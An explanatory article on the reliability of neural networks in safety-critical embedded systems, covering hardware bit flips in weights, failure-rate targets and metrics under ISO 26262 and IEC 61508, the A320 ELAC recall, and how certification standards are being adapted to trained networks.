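# Reliability of neural networks in safety-critical embedded systems: what certification standards ask for and what studies have measured

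## What can fail in a computer that runs a neural network?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that detects patterns in an image by sliding small grids of learned numbers over it in successive layers. Such networks now run on embedded computers, the computers built into cars, aircraft, industrial machines and satellites, where a wrong output can injure people. Engineers have long managed that danger in conventional electronics through functional safety standards, which limit how often hardware may fail dangerously and prescribe a disciplined way of developing software. However, the committees that wrote these standards had ordinary programs and circuits in mind. Since about 2017, researchers have also deliberately corrupted networks, or exposed the chips that run them to particle beams, to find out how hardware faults affect the output. Understanding either the standards or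 the experiments requires a rough idea of how a network computes and where the chip stores its numbers.

### One image through a small network

For example, a toy network has to classify a grey image as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The image has 32 by 32 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network's first layer has eight kernels, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. To apply a kernel, the chip multiplies each pixel in a 3-by-3 patch of the image by the weight in the same position and adds up the nine products. The running total is called a partial sum.

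Suppose a kernel has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9), the sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4, a strong response to a vertical edge. A uniform patch gives 0, and an edge from bright to dark gives −2.4. The network then moves the kernel by one pixel and computes the sum again. There are 30 × 30 = 900 positions, so each kernel produces a map of 900 numbers.

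The network then applies an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero, so the −2.4 becomes 0 while the 2.4 is unchanged. The results are called activations. They are computed from the current input, so they change with every image. Pooling then shrinks each map to 15 by 15, typically by keeping only the largest number in every 2-by-2 block. A real network repeats these steps many times, so that later kernels respond to combinations of edges, then to shapes. The toy network does them only once before its last layer, which is "fully connected" and takes all 8 × 225 = 1,800 activations as input. For each of the two possible answers, this layer multiplies every activation by a separate weight and adds up the products to get a score. The network chooses the answer with the higher score.

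Each of the 72 kernel weights is used in 900 multiplications per image, while each of the 3,600 weights in the last layer is used in only one. An error in a kernel weight can therefore disturb a whole map, whereas an error in a last-layer weight affects only one term of one score. Real networks are much larger. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses Tiny YOLO, a small object detector with about 8.8 million weights, as a test case. At 32 bits per weight, about 282 million bits could be wrong.

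### Where the numbers sit on the chip

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that does a network's multiplications and additions in parallel. Li, Hari and colleagues describe the usual layout in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. Weights and input data start out in DRAM, a large memory outside the accelerator. The accelerator copies what it needs into its own global buffer, and from there into an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier and an adder. In Eyeriss, the research design they modelled, each processing element also has three small memories, one each for weights, input activations and partial sums. Latches, tiny circuits that hold a value briefly between steps, connect the parts. Finished activations go back to the buffer and become the next layer's input.

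Control logic directs the computation by counting loops and working out which address to read next. An error there can send a correct number to the wrong place or make a loop run forever, even though control logic holds no weights or activations.

How long a wrong bit matters depends on where it is. A wrong bit in a latch spoils perhaps one product. One in a processing element's weight memory spoils every product until the chip loads the next batch of weights, and one in DRAM can affect every image from then on.

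### Three ways to miss a pedestrian

A random hardware failure can cause a car's neural network to miss a pedestrian that an identical car without the fault would have detected in the same situation. These failures happen at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate their rate. For example, a particle may flip a bit in one of the network's weights, or a transistor may wear out.

The cause may instead be a systematic fault, which is an error in specification, design, data or code that is present in every copy of the product. For example, a programmer may have swapped the red and blue channels in the code that feeds camera images to the network. Every car with that release would have the same error, and a backup computer running the same code would miss the person too.

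A neural network can also give a wrong answer when nothing is broken. For example, it may classify a person under an umbrella in poor light as a street sign because its training images included few such people. This is a performance insufficiency, the network's inability to give the right answer on some inputs although the hardware and code work as intended. It is ordinary, since, as Ruospo and colleagues remark, AI models are never 100% accurate even without faults.

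An investigator could start by replaying the recorded image on another car's computer. If the pedestrian now appears in the output, the original car's hardware is suspect. If every car misses the pedestrian, the investigator has to look for a mistake that someone made. If there is none, the miss is a performance insufficiency. The boundary between performance insufficiencies and systematic faults is not sharp. If the data specification called for pictures of people under umbrellas and the team never collected them, the same miss is a systematic fault.

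In safety calculations, a failure rate per hour works well for faults caused by worn transistors and stray particles, but poorly for coding errors or gaps in the training data. Those cause failures whenever the triggering scene comes up, and how often that happens depends on where people drive.

### Soft errors, permanent faults and silent corruption

Random hardware failures can be temporary or permanent. A soft error is a temporary change in stored or computed bits that doesn't damage the circuit, usually caused by a high-energy particle striking the chip. In aviation, a bit flip caused by a single particle is commonly called a single event upset (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). Particle strikes, wear and ageing can also cause permanent faults, such as a circuit node stuck at 0 or 1.

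How long a temporary fault lasts depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a latch is gone almost at once, but a flipped bit in a stored weight stays until something rewrites the memory, which in a car may not happen before the next start. Ruospo and colleagues treat corrupted weights as permanent faults, partly because a running network only reads its weights, so flipped bits can accumulate. A permanent fault can be harmless for years. For example, a memory cell stuck at 0 has no effect as long as the bit that belongs there is 0.

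Some faults make the program crash or hang. A watchdog timer, a circuit that monitors a regular signal from the program, can detect this and restart the computer, and the rest of the car can react. Other faults cause silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result delivered without any error signal. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a truck as a bird after a soft error.

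Researchers do not agree on how wrong a result must be to count as a failure. Li and colleagues mainly check whether the top-ranked class differs from the one the same network gives without the fault. Ruospo and colleagues also call a fault "unsafe" if the top class stays the same but its confidence score changes by more than 5%. For an object detector, they count faults that change the number of objects, change a label, or shift the position of the top-ranked box by more than 5%. In one of their pictures, the fault-free network detects four objects, while the faulty one detects only a bike and a car.

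Both teams compare the faulty run with the fault-free run, not with the correct answer. If the network misses a pedestrian both with and without the fault, they count no corruption. A network can therefore have a low SDC rate and still make many mistakes.

### Failures in time

Engineers state the rate of random hardware failures in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues give 10 FIT as the limit on soft errors for a car's main chip under the strictest grade of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. At that rate, one device would fail on average once per 100 million hours, or about once every 11,400 years of continuous operation.

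In a fleet of a million devices running continuously, the same 10 FIT gives one failure every 100 hours, or about 88 a year. If the devices are in cars that each run one hour a day, the fleet has three or four failures a year.

The figure of 11,400 years assumes a constant failure rate, but the chip will wear out long before then, so the figure doesn't predict how long a chip will last. It is more useful as a probability. A car that runs for 10,000 hours in its life has about one chance in 10,000 of such a failure. A FIT value is also hard to interpret without knowing what its author counted as a failure. The rate of flipped bits in a chip can be far higher than the rate of changed answers, because many flips don't affect the output.

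### One flipped bit in one weight

Why many flips do nothing, and a few do a great deal, is easiest to see in a single number. The common 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction / 2^23).

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent field of 126 and a fraction of zero, since 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5.

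| Stored weight | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 01111110 | 00000000000000000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01111110 | 00000000000000000000001 | 0.50000006 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11111110 | 00000000000000000000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

With an activation of 0.8, the correct product is 0.4. The flip in the fraction changes the product in the eighth decimal place, which matters only if the final scores are nearly tied. The flip in the exponent changes it to about 1.4 × 10^38, which makes every other term in the sum negligible. ReLU leaves the sum unchanged because it is positive, and max pooling keeps it because it is the largest value in its block. If the weight had been −0.5, the sum would have been hugely negative and ReLU would have turned it into zero, which is still wrong but a much milder error.

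In this format, the highest exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Trained weights are mostly small, so flipping that bit nearly always makes the weight larger, and a weight smaller than 1 in magnitude is multiplied by 2^128. For the same reason, a memory cell stuck at 1 in that position does severe damage, while one stuck at 0 usually does no harm. Experiments confirm the importance of the exponent, though chips that store weights as 8-bit integers have no exponent.

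### The A320 recall of November 2025

A bit flip is suspected of causing an Airbus A320 to pitch down without a command on 30 October 2025. The aircraft, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The suspected computer was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces for pitch and roll. It ran conventional flight-control software, not a neural network.

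On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". According to Airbus' alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the vulnerability affected one hardware version, ELAC B, running one software release, L104. Earlier releases on the same hardware were not vulnerable, so the remedy was to return to one of them before the next flight, which took about three hours. Aviation Daily's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that operators of some 6,000 aircraft had to act over a single weekend.

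The European regulator, EASA, made the change mandatory the same day but explained it more cautiously than the manufacturer did. In its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), EASA called an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could in the worst case overload the aircraft's structure. It did not mention radiation. The current version, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), keeps the requirement, allows other unaffected ELACs as replacements, and does not mention radiation either. In a notice about this version, EASA (2026) referred to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

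The Sun is a doubtful cause. In University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), two researchers at the Surrey Space Centre found the reference to intense solar radiation puzzling, since radiation at that altitude was normal on the day. The Belgian space-weather centre STCE, in *Single Event Upset*, considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. STCE also reports that Airbus engineers settled on radiation after running scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruling out everything except a single event upset. This is weaker evidence than finding the flipped bit. The NTSB's investigation remains open and has so far recorded only a concern about the design of the ELAC software. Daniels, who co-wrote the aviation software standard DO-178C, guesses that L104 introduced a function that the computer's channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection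 in the software itself.

If Airbus is right about the upset, the incident had both a random and a systematic cause. The random cause was a particle strike, which happens just as often to computers with the old software. The systematic cause was a weakness, introduced with L104 and present in every copy, that allowed the effect of a strike to reach the elevator.

Stray particles are also sometimes more common than a limit of 10 FIT might suggest. A solar storm on 11 November 2025, after the JetBlue flight, briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, and STCE quotes an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak. Tiny YOLO's weights take up about 35 megabytes. At that rate, in memory without error correction, about two of their bits would flip every hour, and the highest exponent bit of some weight would flip roughly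 once every 15 hours.

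## What do functional-safety standards ask of a critical embedded system?

Functional-safety standards set numerical limits for random hardware failures and prescribe processes to guard against systematic faults. Both requirements are stricter when a failure could do more harm.

The applicable standard depends on the industry. IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial systems, and ISO (2018) describes ISO 26262 as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Part 5 of ISO 26262 covers hardware, and part 11 gives guidance on applying the standard to chips, for example on estimating their failure rates. In aviation, ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

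IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are both being revised. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition applies. The revision of ISO 26262 is further behind. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of part 5 only on 14 October (ISO, 2026), and the 2018 edition remains in force.

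### From a hazard to an integrity level

Engineers first list malfunctions that could harm people. For electric power steering, these include a loss of assistance and assistance the driver did not ask for. Under ISO 26262, they then rate each malfunction on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how well the driver could control it. The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Only the worst rating on all three scales gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

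Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed is rated ASIL D because it can kill, cars are often on motorways, and few drivers could correct it in time. Engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the steering must not assist unless the driver turns the wheel". The ASIL is assigned to this goal, and every part that must uphold the goal inherits it.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, it instead sets a range for the probability of failing when needed. A network that monitors the road works continuously, so the hourly rates apply. Aviation assigns development assurance levels (DALs) from A to E according to the worst consequence of a failure. Level A is for failures that would be catastrophic, usually causing the loss of the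 aircraft.

| Level | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1 to 10 |
| Aviation, each catastrophic failure condition | about 10^-9 per flight hour at most | 1 at most |

The aviation figure comes from accident statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for less than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allotted each a hundredth of that rate. They also require that no single failure in a large airliner can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is.

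IEC 61508 also sets a limit of 10^-9 per hour, but for a different reason. The draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), makes this the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim for a single safety system because it is about the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

### Process in place of a failure rate

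The same draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements to claim the target failure rate for a function. Software "to SIL 3" has therefore been developed with the methods for SIL 3, but nobody has measured its failures per hour. The draft bases the link between the methods and the failure rate on "experience and judgement".

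The methods are laborious. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to a piece of the design and to a test, and have other people check the result. Higher safety levels require more methods and more independent checkers. ISO 26262 has tables that grade methods as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. A team may use a different method if it justifies the choice in writing.

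DO-178C lists objectives, 71 of them at level A and 26 at level D. Some concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For example, a line of code might sound an alarm if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. At level C, one test that sounds the alarm is enough for that line. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes a second test with the aircraft high and a third with the gear down. DO-254 applies a similar approach to custom chips and programmable logic, whose designs are complex enough to hide mistakes. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to its software levels, and safety engineers may not use a failure rate for software in their calculations as they do for hardware.

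Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) argue in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* that analysis, tool qualification, documentation and audits cost more than the hardware, though they present a cost model without measured costs. Much of this work assumes that people wrote out the system's behaviour line by line, which nobody does for a trained network.

### Three measures for random hardware failures

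For random failures, ISO 26262 has three measures. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) and the latent-fault metric (LFM) are percentages that describe how well the design copes with faults. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is a rate. The chip maker Infineon, in *AURIX™ MCU*, reproduces the targets from the 2018 edition:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
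| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF, per hour | below 10^-7 (100 FIT) | below 10^-7 (100 FIT) | below 10^-8 (10 FIT) |

In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives the same PMHF values from the first edition. The standard requires evaluating the rate for ASIL C and D and recommends it for ASIL B. ASIL A has no target.

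To calculate the measures, engineers estimate the failure rate λ of every safety-related part and sort it by effect. A single-point fault violates the safety goal directly, and no safety mechanism covers the part. If a mechanism does cover the part but misses some of its faults, the missed ones are residual faults. Some faults are dangerous only in combination with another, and such a fault is latent if no mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it. The rest are detected in time or harmless. With sums over all safety-related hardware, the formulas are

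SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) / Σλ

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual).

The PMHF is an estimate of how often random hardware failures cause the hazard. When failure rates are small, it is roughly the sum of the single-point and residual fault rates, plus a usually tiny contribution from pairs of faults.

A mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by their rate, that it detects or controls. Engineers can measure it, but they often take it from part 5, which lists typical coverage of 60%, 90% or 99% for common mechanisms. For example, *In Compliance* takes the 90% coverage for a plausibility check on motor current from that list.

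### An accelerator with 500 FIT

Suppose an accelerator has 400 FIT of temporary faults (soft errors) and 100 FIT of permanent faults. By default, Texas Instruments counts half of the temporary faults in digital logic and memory as harmless, and none of the permanent ones. On that assumption, 200 of the 500 FIT, or 40%, are harmless. A mechanism with 97% diagnostic coverage catches 291 of the remaining 300 FIT and leaves 9.

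The remaining 9 FIT is under 10 FIT. However, the SPFM is 1 − 9/500 = 98.2%, which is enough for ASIL C but below the 99% required for ASIL D. To reach 99%, the mechanism may leave at most 5 FIT, so it needs at least 98.3% coverage.

It makes sense to fail a design on its SPFM even if its dangerous failures appear rare enough, because the estimated failure rate may be wrong. The figure of 9 FIT depends on the estimate of 500 FIT, and In Compliance warns that failure data for electronic components vary widely. If the true rate were 1,000 FIT, the same design would leave 18 FIT, but its SPFM would still be 98.2%. The SPFM is therefore a useful check on the design even when the failure data are poor. A limit on the rate is still necessary, since a chip with 5,000 FIT and an SPFM of 99% leaves 50 FIT.

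The SPFM and the fault rate also diverge for a real chip, the TCAN1167-Q1, which is made for in-car data networks. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that its chip has 19.08 FIT of safety-related faults, of which 3.67 FIT remain dangerous. That dangerous rate is far below 10 FIT, but the SPFM is about 81%, below even the target for ASIL B. This doesn't rule out using the chip in an ASIL D system, because the targets apply to the whole system and other parts may detect the chip's faults.

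IEC 61508 has a comparable ratio, the safe failure fraction. Under one of the standard's two routes, a complex component working alone needs a fraction of at least 99% to support anything above SIL 2. The accelerator falls short of that too, even though 9 FIT is within the band for SIL 4.

The share of faults that are harmless matters as much as the coverage. If two thirds of the accelerator's faults were harmless instead of 40%, the same mechanism would leave 5 FIT and the design would just reach 99%. If none were harmless, it would leave 15 FIT and miss both targets. For a neural network, the harmless share depends largely on masking, in which a fault's effect disappears before it reaches the output. Fault-injection experiments can measure this share. In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation*, Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues (2020) set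 out to identify the faults that engineers could count as safe under ISO 26262. They ran their small digit-recognition network on 2,023 images. A fault that changes no answer on those images could still change one on another image, so a manufacturer would need a further argument before calling it harmless.

### Latent faults and the time to react

A power-steering example from *In Compliance* shows why latent faults have their own metric. A driver chip feeds current to the steering motor, and an overcurrent fault in the chip, with an estimated rate of 28 FIT, could turn the wheels without a command. A plausibility check compares the measured current with the commanded current and opens a relay if they disagree. The check covers 90% of these faults, which leaves 2.8 FIT as residual faults. It controls the other 25.2 FIT as long as the relay works. If the relay's contacts have welded shut,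 the car still steers normally, so nobody notices the problem until the driver chip also fails.

This barely affects the PMHF. Suppose the relay fails in this way at 100 FIT and nothing ever tests it. Over the 9,500 hours that In Compliance assumes for a car's life, the chance that the relay is already broken when the driver chip fails averages about 1 in 2,100. That adds only about 0.01 FIT. But the LFM would be 20% in a system of just these two parts, because 100 of the 125.2 FIT that are not residual would be latent. Testing the relay at every start would raise the LFM to 96% if the test found 95% of the relay's faults.

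For ASIL C and D, ISO suggests testing at least once per power cycle, unless the safety concept specifies another interval. In an accelerator, a defect in the circuit that corrects errors in the weight memory is like the welded relay, because it has no effect until a bit in a weight flips.

A mechanism must also be fast enough for the fault to be detected and the car brought to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. This interval is the time from a fault to the dangerous event it would cause if no mechanism intervened. ISO allows slower mechanisms in the design but does not let engineers count them in the metrics.

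For example, suppose the 500 FIT accelerator detects obstacles for emergency braking and the interval is 200 milliseconds, or six camera images at 30 per second. A program that compares all stored weights with a checksum every ten seconds would find nearly every flipped weight, but on average five seconds after the flip. At 100 km/h the car covers about 140 metres in that time. Because detection would be too slow, the program's coverage would count as zero. If it were the only mechanism, 300 FIT would remain and the SPFM would drop to 40%.

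### What the limit of 10 FIT covers

The limit of 10 FIT is the PMHF target for ASIL D. It applies to the whole system that performs the function, and it covers safety-goal violations that the safety mechanisms fail to prevent, whether permanent faults or soft errors cause them. Each safety goal has its own calculation. In the emergency-braking example, the camera, accelerator, power supply and brake controller share the same 10 FIT. ISO notes that companies developing a system together can divide the target among themselves, so the accelerator's supplier may have to stay within 1 or 2 FIT.

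Research papers often restate the target as a limit for a single chip or component. Ahmadilivani, Barbareschi and colleagues write in *Special Session* (2023) that "particular hardware components" may have at most 10 failures in a billion hours. Li and colleagues apply this limit to the whole chip that runs the network, and add that the accelerator's limit should be much lower because it takes up only part of that chip.

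Li and colleagues also corrected their wording in one place. In their introduction, they write that the standard "suggests" a rate of silent data corruption below 10 FIT for the chip, and they explain in a footnote that this sentence differs from the accepted version of the paper. They don't give the earlier wording, but a later passage still has "requires". "Suggests" is more accurate, because Infineon labels the values a "possible source" for a project's targets in its table headings, and ISO 26262 also allows engineers to assess each cause of a violation separately instead of calculating a total rate. But the corrected sentence still applies the limit to a chip and counts corrupted outputs, whereas the standard counts violations of a safety goal.

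Treating 10 FIT as a limit for the chip alone can make a chip look worse or better than it is. Suppose an experiment finds 40 FIT of changed answers in an unprotected accelerator. That is over the limit, but a safety mechanism with 97% coverage would leave 1.2 FIT, and not every changed answer endangers anyone. Another unprotected accelerator, with 8 FIT of changed answers from soft errors, would be under the limit, but its permanent faults and the failures of the camera, power supply and brakes may well add more than the remaining 2 FIT. The measured rate doesn't show whether either design meets the SPFM and LFM targets.

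Li and colleagues conclude that the Eyeriss accelerator can exceed the standard's limit by orders of magnitude without protection, and that their protections bring it back within the limit. Their simulations support the first conclusion as a warning about unprotected memories, but they don't establish compliance because they leave out permanent faults, the control logic, the main processor, the main memory and the rest of the car.

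The target failure rate for a network depends on the ASIL of the safety goal, so it is not always 10 FIT. Andreasyan and colleagues describe cars in which ASIL D braking and steering share hardware with ASIL B perception, where CNNs are usually used. If perception is ASIL B because its safety goal is ASIL B, the target is 100 FIT and is only a recommendation. Perception can also be ASIL B because engineers have split an ASIL D goal between, for example, a camera system and an independent radar. In that case, the 10 FIT target still applies to the two systems combined.

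## How do the standards apply to a trained network?

Standards for safety-critical software assume that people can read the code. In a conventional emergency-braking program, one line may apply the brakes when the distance to an obstacle is shorter than the stopping distance, and a reviewer can compare that line with its requirement. A network that finds the obstacle in a camera image contains millions of weights instead, and no reviewer can tell whether a weight of 0.0132 should have been 0.0135. Committees for cars, industrial machines and aircraft have therefore written additional documents that largely replace evidence about code with evidence about data and measured performance. They have changed the hardware requirements much less.

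### Tracing, review and coverage

Engineers can trace the requirement "detect pedestrians" to a network as a whole but not to particular weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret the weights. The trace has to run through the data instead, from the requirement to a specification of the images to collect (for example, people under umbrellas at dusk), then to the images, the training run and the file of weights. Such a trace is useful after an accident because it shows whether anyone collected the specified images, but it doesn't establish that the network will recognise pedestrians under umbrellas in new images.

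No one can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) observe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a training set takes the place of the specification and is necessarily incomplete. They suggest partial specifications where possible. For example, pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so a program can reject any taller detection. That rule removes some false alarms, but it doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian.

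Code review can still catch mistakes in the program that runs the network, such as swapped colour channels. But that program is mostly loops, multiplications and additions, and it is the same whether the weights are good or bad, so reviewers also have to examine the training images, labels and procedure. They can also use heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. A heat map centred on an umbrella would suggest why the network missed the person under it, though only for that one image.

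Branch coverage is the share of decisions in the code for which the tests have produced both outcomes. In the earlier toy network, the typical decision is whether ReLU replaces a number with zero. A photograph with edges in both directions gives positive and negative values among the 7,200 sums, so a single image exercises both branches. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can reach 100% coverage in real networks too, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Testing more images then cannot raise the coverage. Engineers can instead record which operating conditions their test images cover, such as lighting, weather and distance, but someone has to decide which conditions matter.

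Errors that the tests do find cause another difficulty. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW justified its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They consider the most serious obstacle to using ISO 26262 for such a system to be the expectation that engineers will resolve every error they identify. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate that person to within one metre along the road. Enough testing will always find a case that violates it. Retraining may fix that case, but it can also produce a network with a very different internal structure, so engineers cannot simply reuse the earlier test results. ISO 26262 allows a failure rate above zero only for random hardware failures.

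### What remains of the software methods

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 75 development methods. Salay and colleagues judged which of them work for a learned component. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only for individual software units and would program the architecture around them conventionally, which left 34 unit-level methods to assess.

Some of the 34 methods, such as testing boundary values, apply unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code. About 40% (13 or 14 methods) do not apply at all because they concern the code itself. For example, part 6 discourages using one variable name for several purposes, and a network has no variable names.

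The share was about 40% whether the three researchers counted all the methods or only those that the standard recommends. Many highly recommended methods did apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. The count is only a rough measure of the misfit, because it rests on the researchers' judgement of the 2011 edition and gives a naming rule the same weight as a test method.

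Salay and colleagues count fault injection among the directly applicable methods, since engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. A manufacturer can therefore present such an experiment as an established software method. However, part 6 sets no pass mark for it, such as a maximum share of injected faults that may change the network's output.

Salay and colleagues propose that ISO 26262 state what each method should achieve, such as a clearer implementation, and leave the means open. They also advise against letting a single network do everything from camera image to steering command, because the standard relies on dividing a system into parts that assessors can examine separately. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts the requirements of part 6 one by one to supervised learning, in which a network trains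 on examples labelled with the right answer. It adds requirements where the existing ones leave gaps, and describes the understanding of the subject as "still in its infancy".

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the industrial standard, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of methods for software architecture. The table marks it as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4 and gives no recommendation either way for SIL 1. The entry covers AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a running system, such as a program that detects a failing sensor and reconfigures the controller. It does not cover a network that detects people near a press, because that network performs the safety function itself. People sometimes read the entry as a ban, but even for fault correction, developers may use AI if they explain why during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

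This entry therefore neither permits nor prohibits the people-detecting network. Its maker must still meet the rest of IEC 61508-3, which assumes that people can analyse the software. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) states that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

### Failures without a fault

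ISO 26262 covers deviations from a specification. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. If the specification doesn't require an automated car to slow down for bad road surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, so applying the standard does not lead to a safety mechanism. ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap for cars by covering hazards from performance insufficiencies, inadequate specifications and foreseeable misuse.

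Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness. Suppose tests show that a network misses pedestrians in front of a low sun. The team can retrain the network, add a radar or prevent the system from operating when the sun is low, but it must then test again. It must also show that few unknown dangerous situations remain, which takes long and varied driving on the road or in simulation.

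The standard does not set an acceptable rate of such failures, so the manufacturer has to derive one from a general principle. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list several such principles, including that the new system must be at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. Engineers then turn the chosen principle into measurable targets for particular classes of driving scenario.

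The acceptable failure rate can be high by the standards of hardware safety. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system is allowed to lose the lane once every 1,000 hours, because a separate limiter prevents violent steering and the driver can correct milder errors. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Demonstrating 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours) in the same way would take 300 million hours, or about 34 years with 1,000 cars driving day and night.

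Werling and colleagues avoid such test programmes by testing the parts separately and calculating how often the combination fails. In their simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. To allow for the uncertainty in such small counts, they use failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that at least two sensors fail together is then about 1.1 × 10^-5 per encounter. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would have taken roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure.

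The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a single circumstance, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, caused all three to fail once in every 1,000 encounters on average, the true failure probability would be about 90 times the calculated one. The thousand encounters might not reveal this, because there is about a 37% chance that none of them would include the circumstance.

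For cars that drive without supervision, ISO 21448 suggests dividing the target for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues criticize it for being vague about how to do this. For example, it does not tell an engineer how often a pedestrian-detection network may fail.

### Data sets as safety evidence

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. The main piece of evidence is an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to its supporting evidence. Much of that evidence concerns data. Each data set has its own life cycle, in which engineers analyse how defects could cause harm, write requirements, check the data against them and maintain the data set. They also test the network on its own and in the car, monitor it on the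 road, and validate and approve it again after retraining.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found that automotive standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life cycle. The survey appeared a month before ISO/PAS 8800, which covers both at length. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers metrics and thresholds, but it does not supply the missing number. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that somebody has already divided the vehicle's target and assigned a share to the AI component.

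TR 5469, the technical report for industry, is guidance and sets no limit on wrong answers. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It classifies AI technology by how fully engineers can show that it complies with existing standards, and each use by its influence on safety. Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, they choose the properties the system needs, such as robustness, and look for evidence of those properties at three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it and producing outputs.

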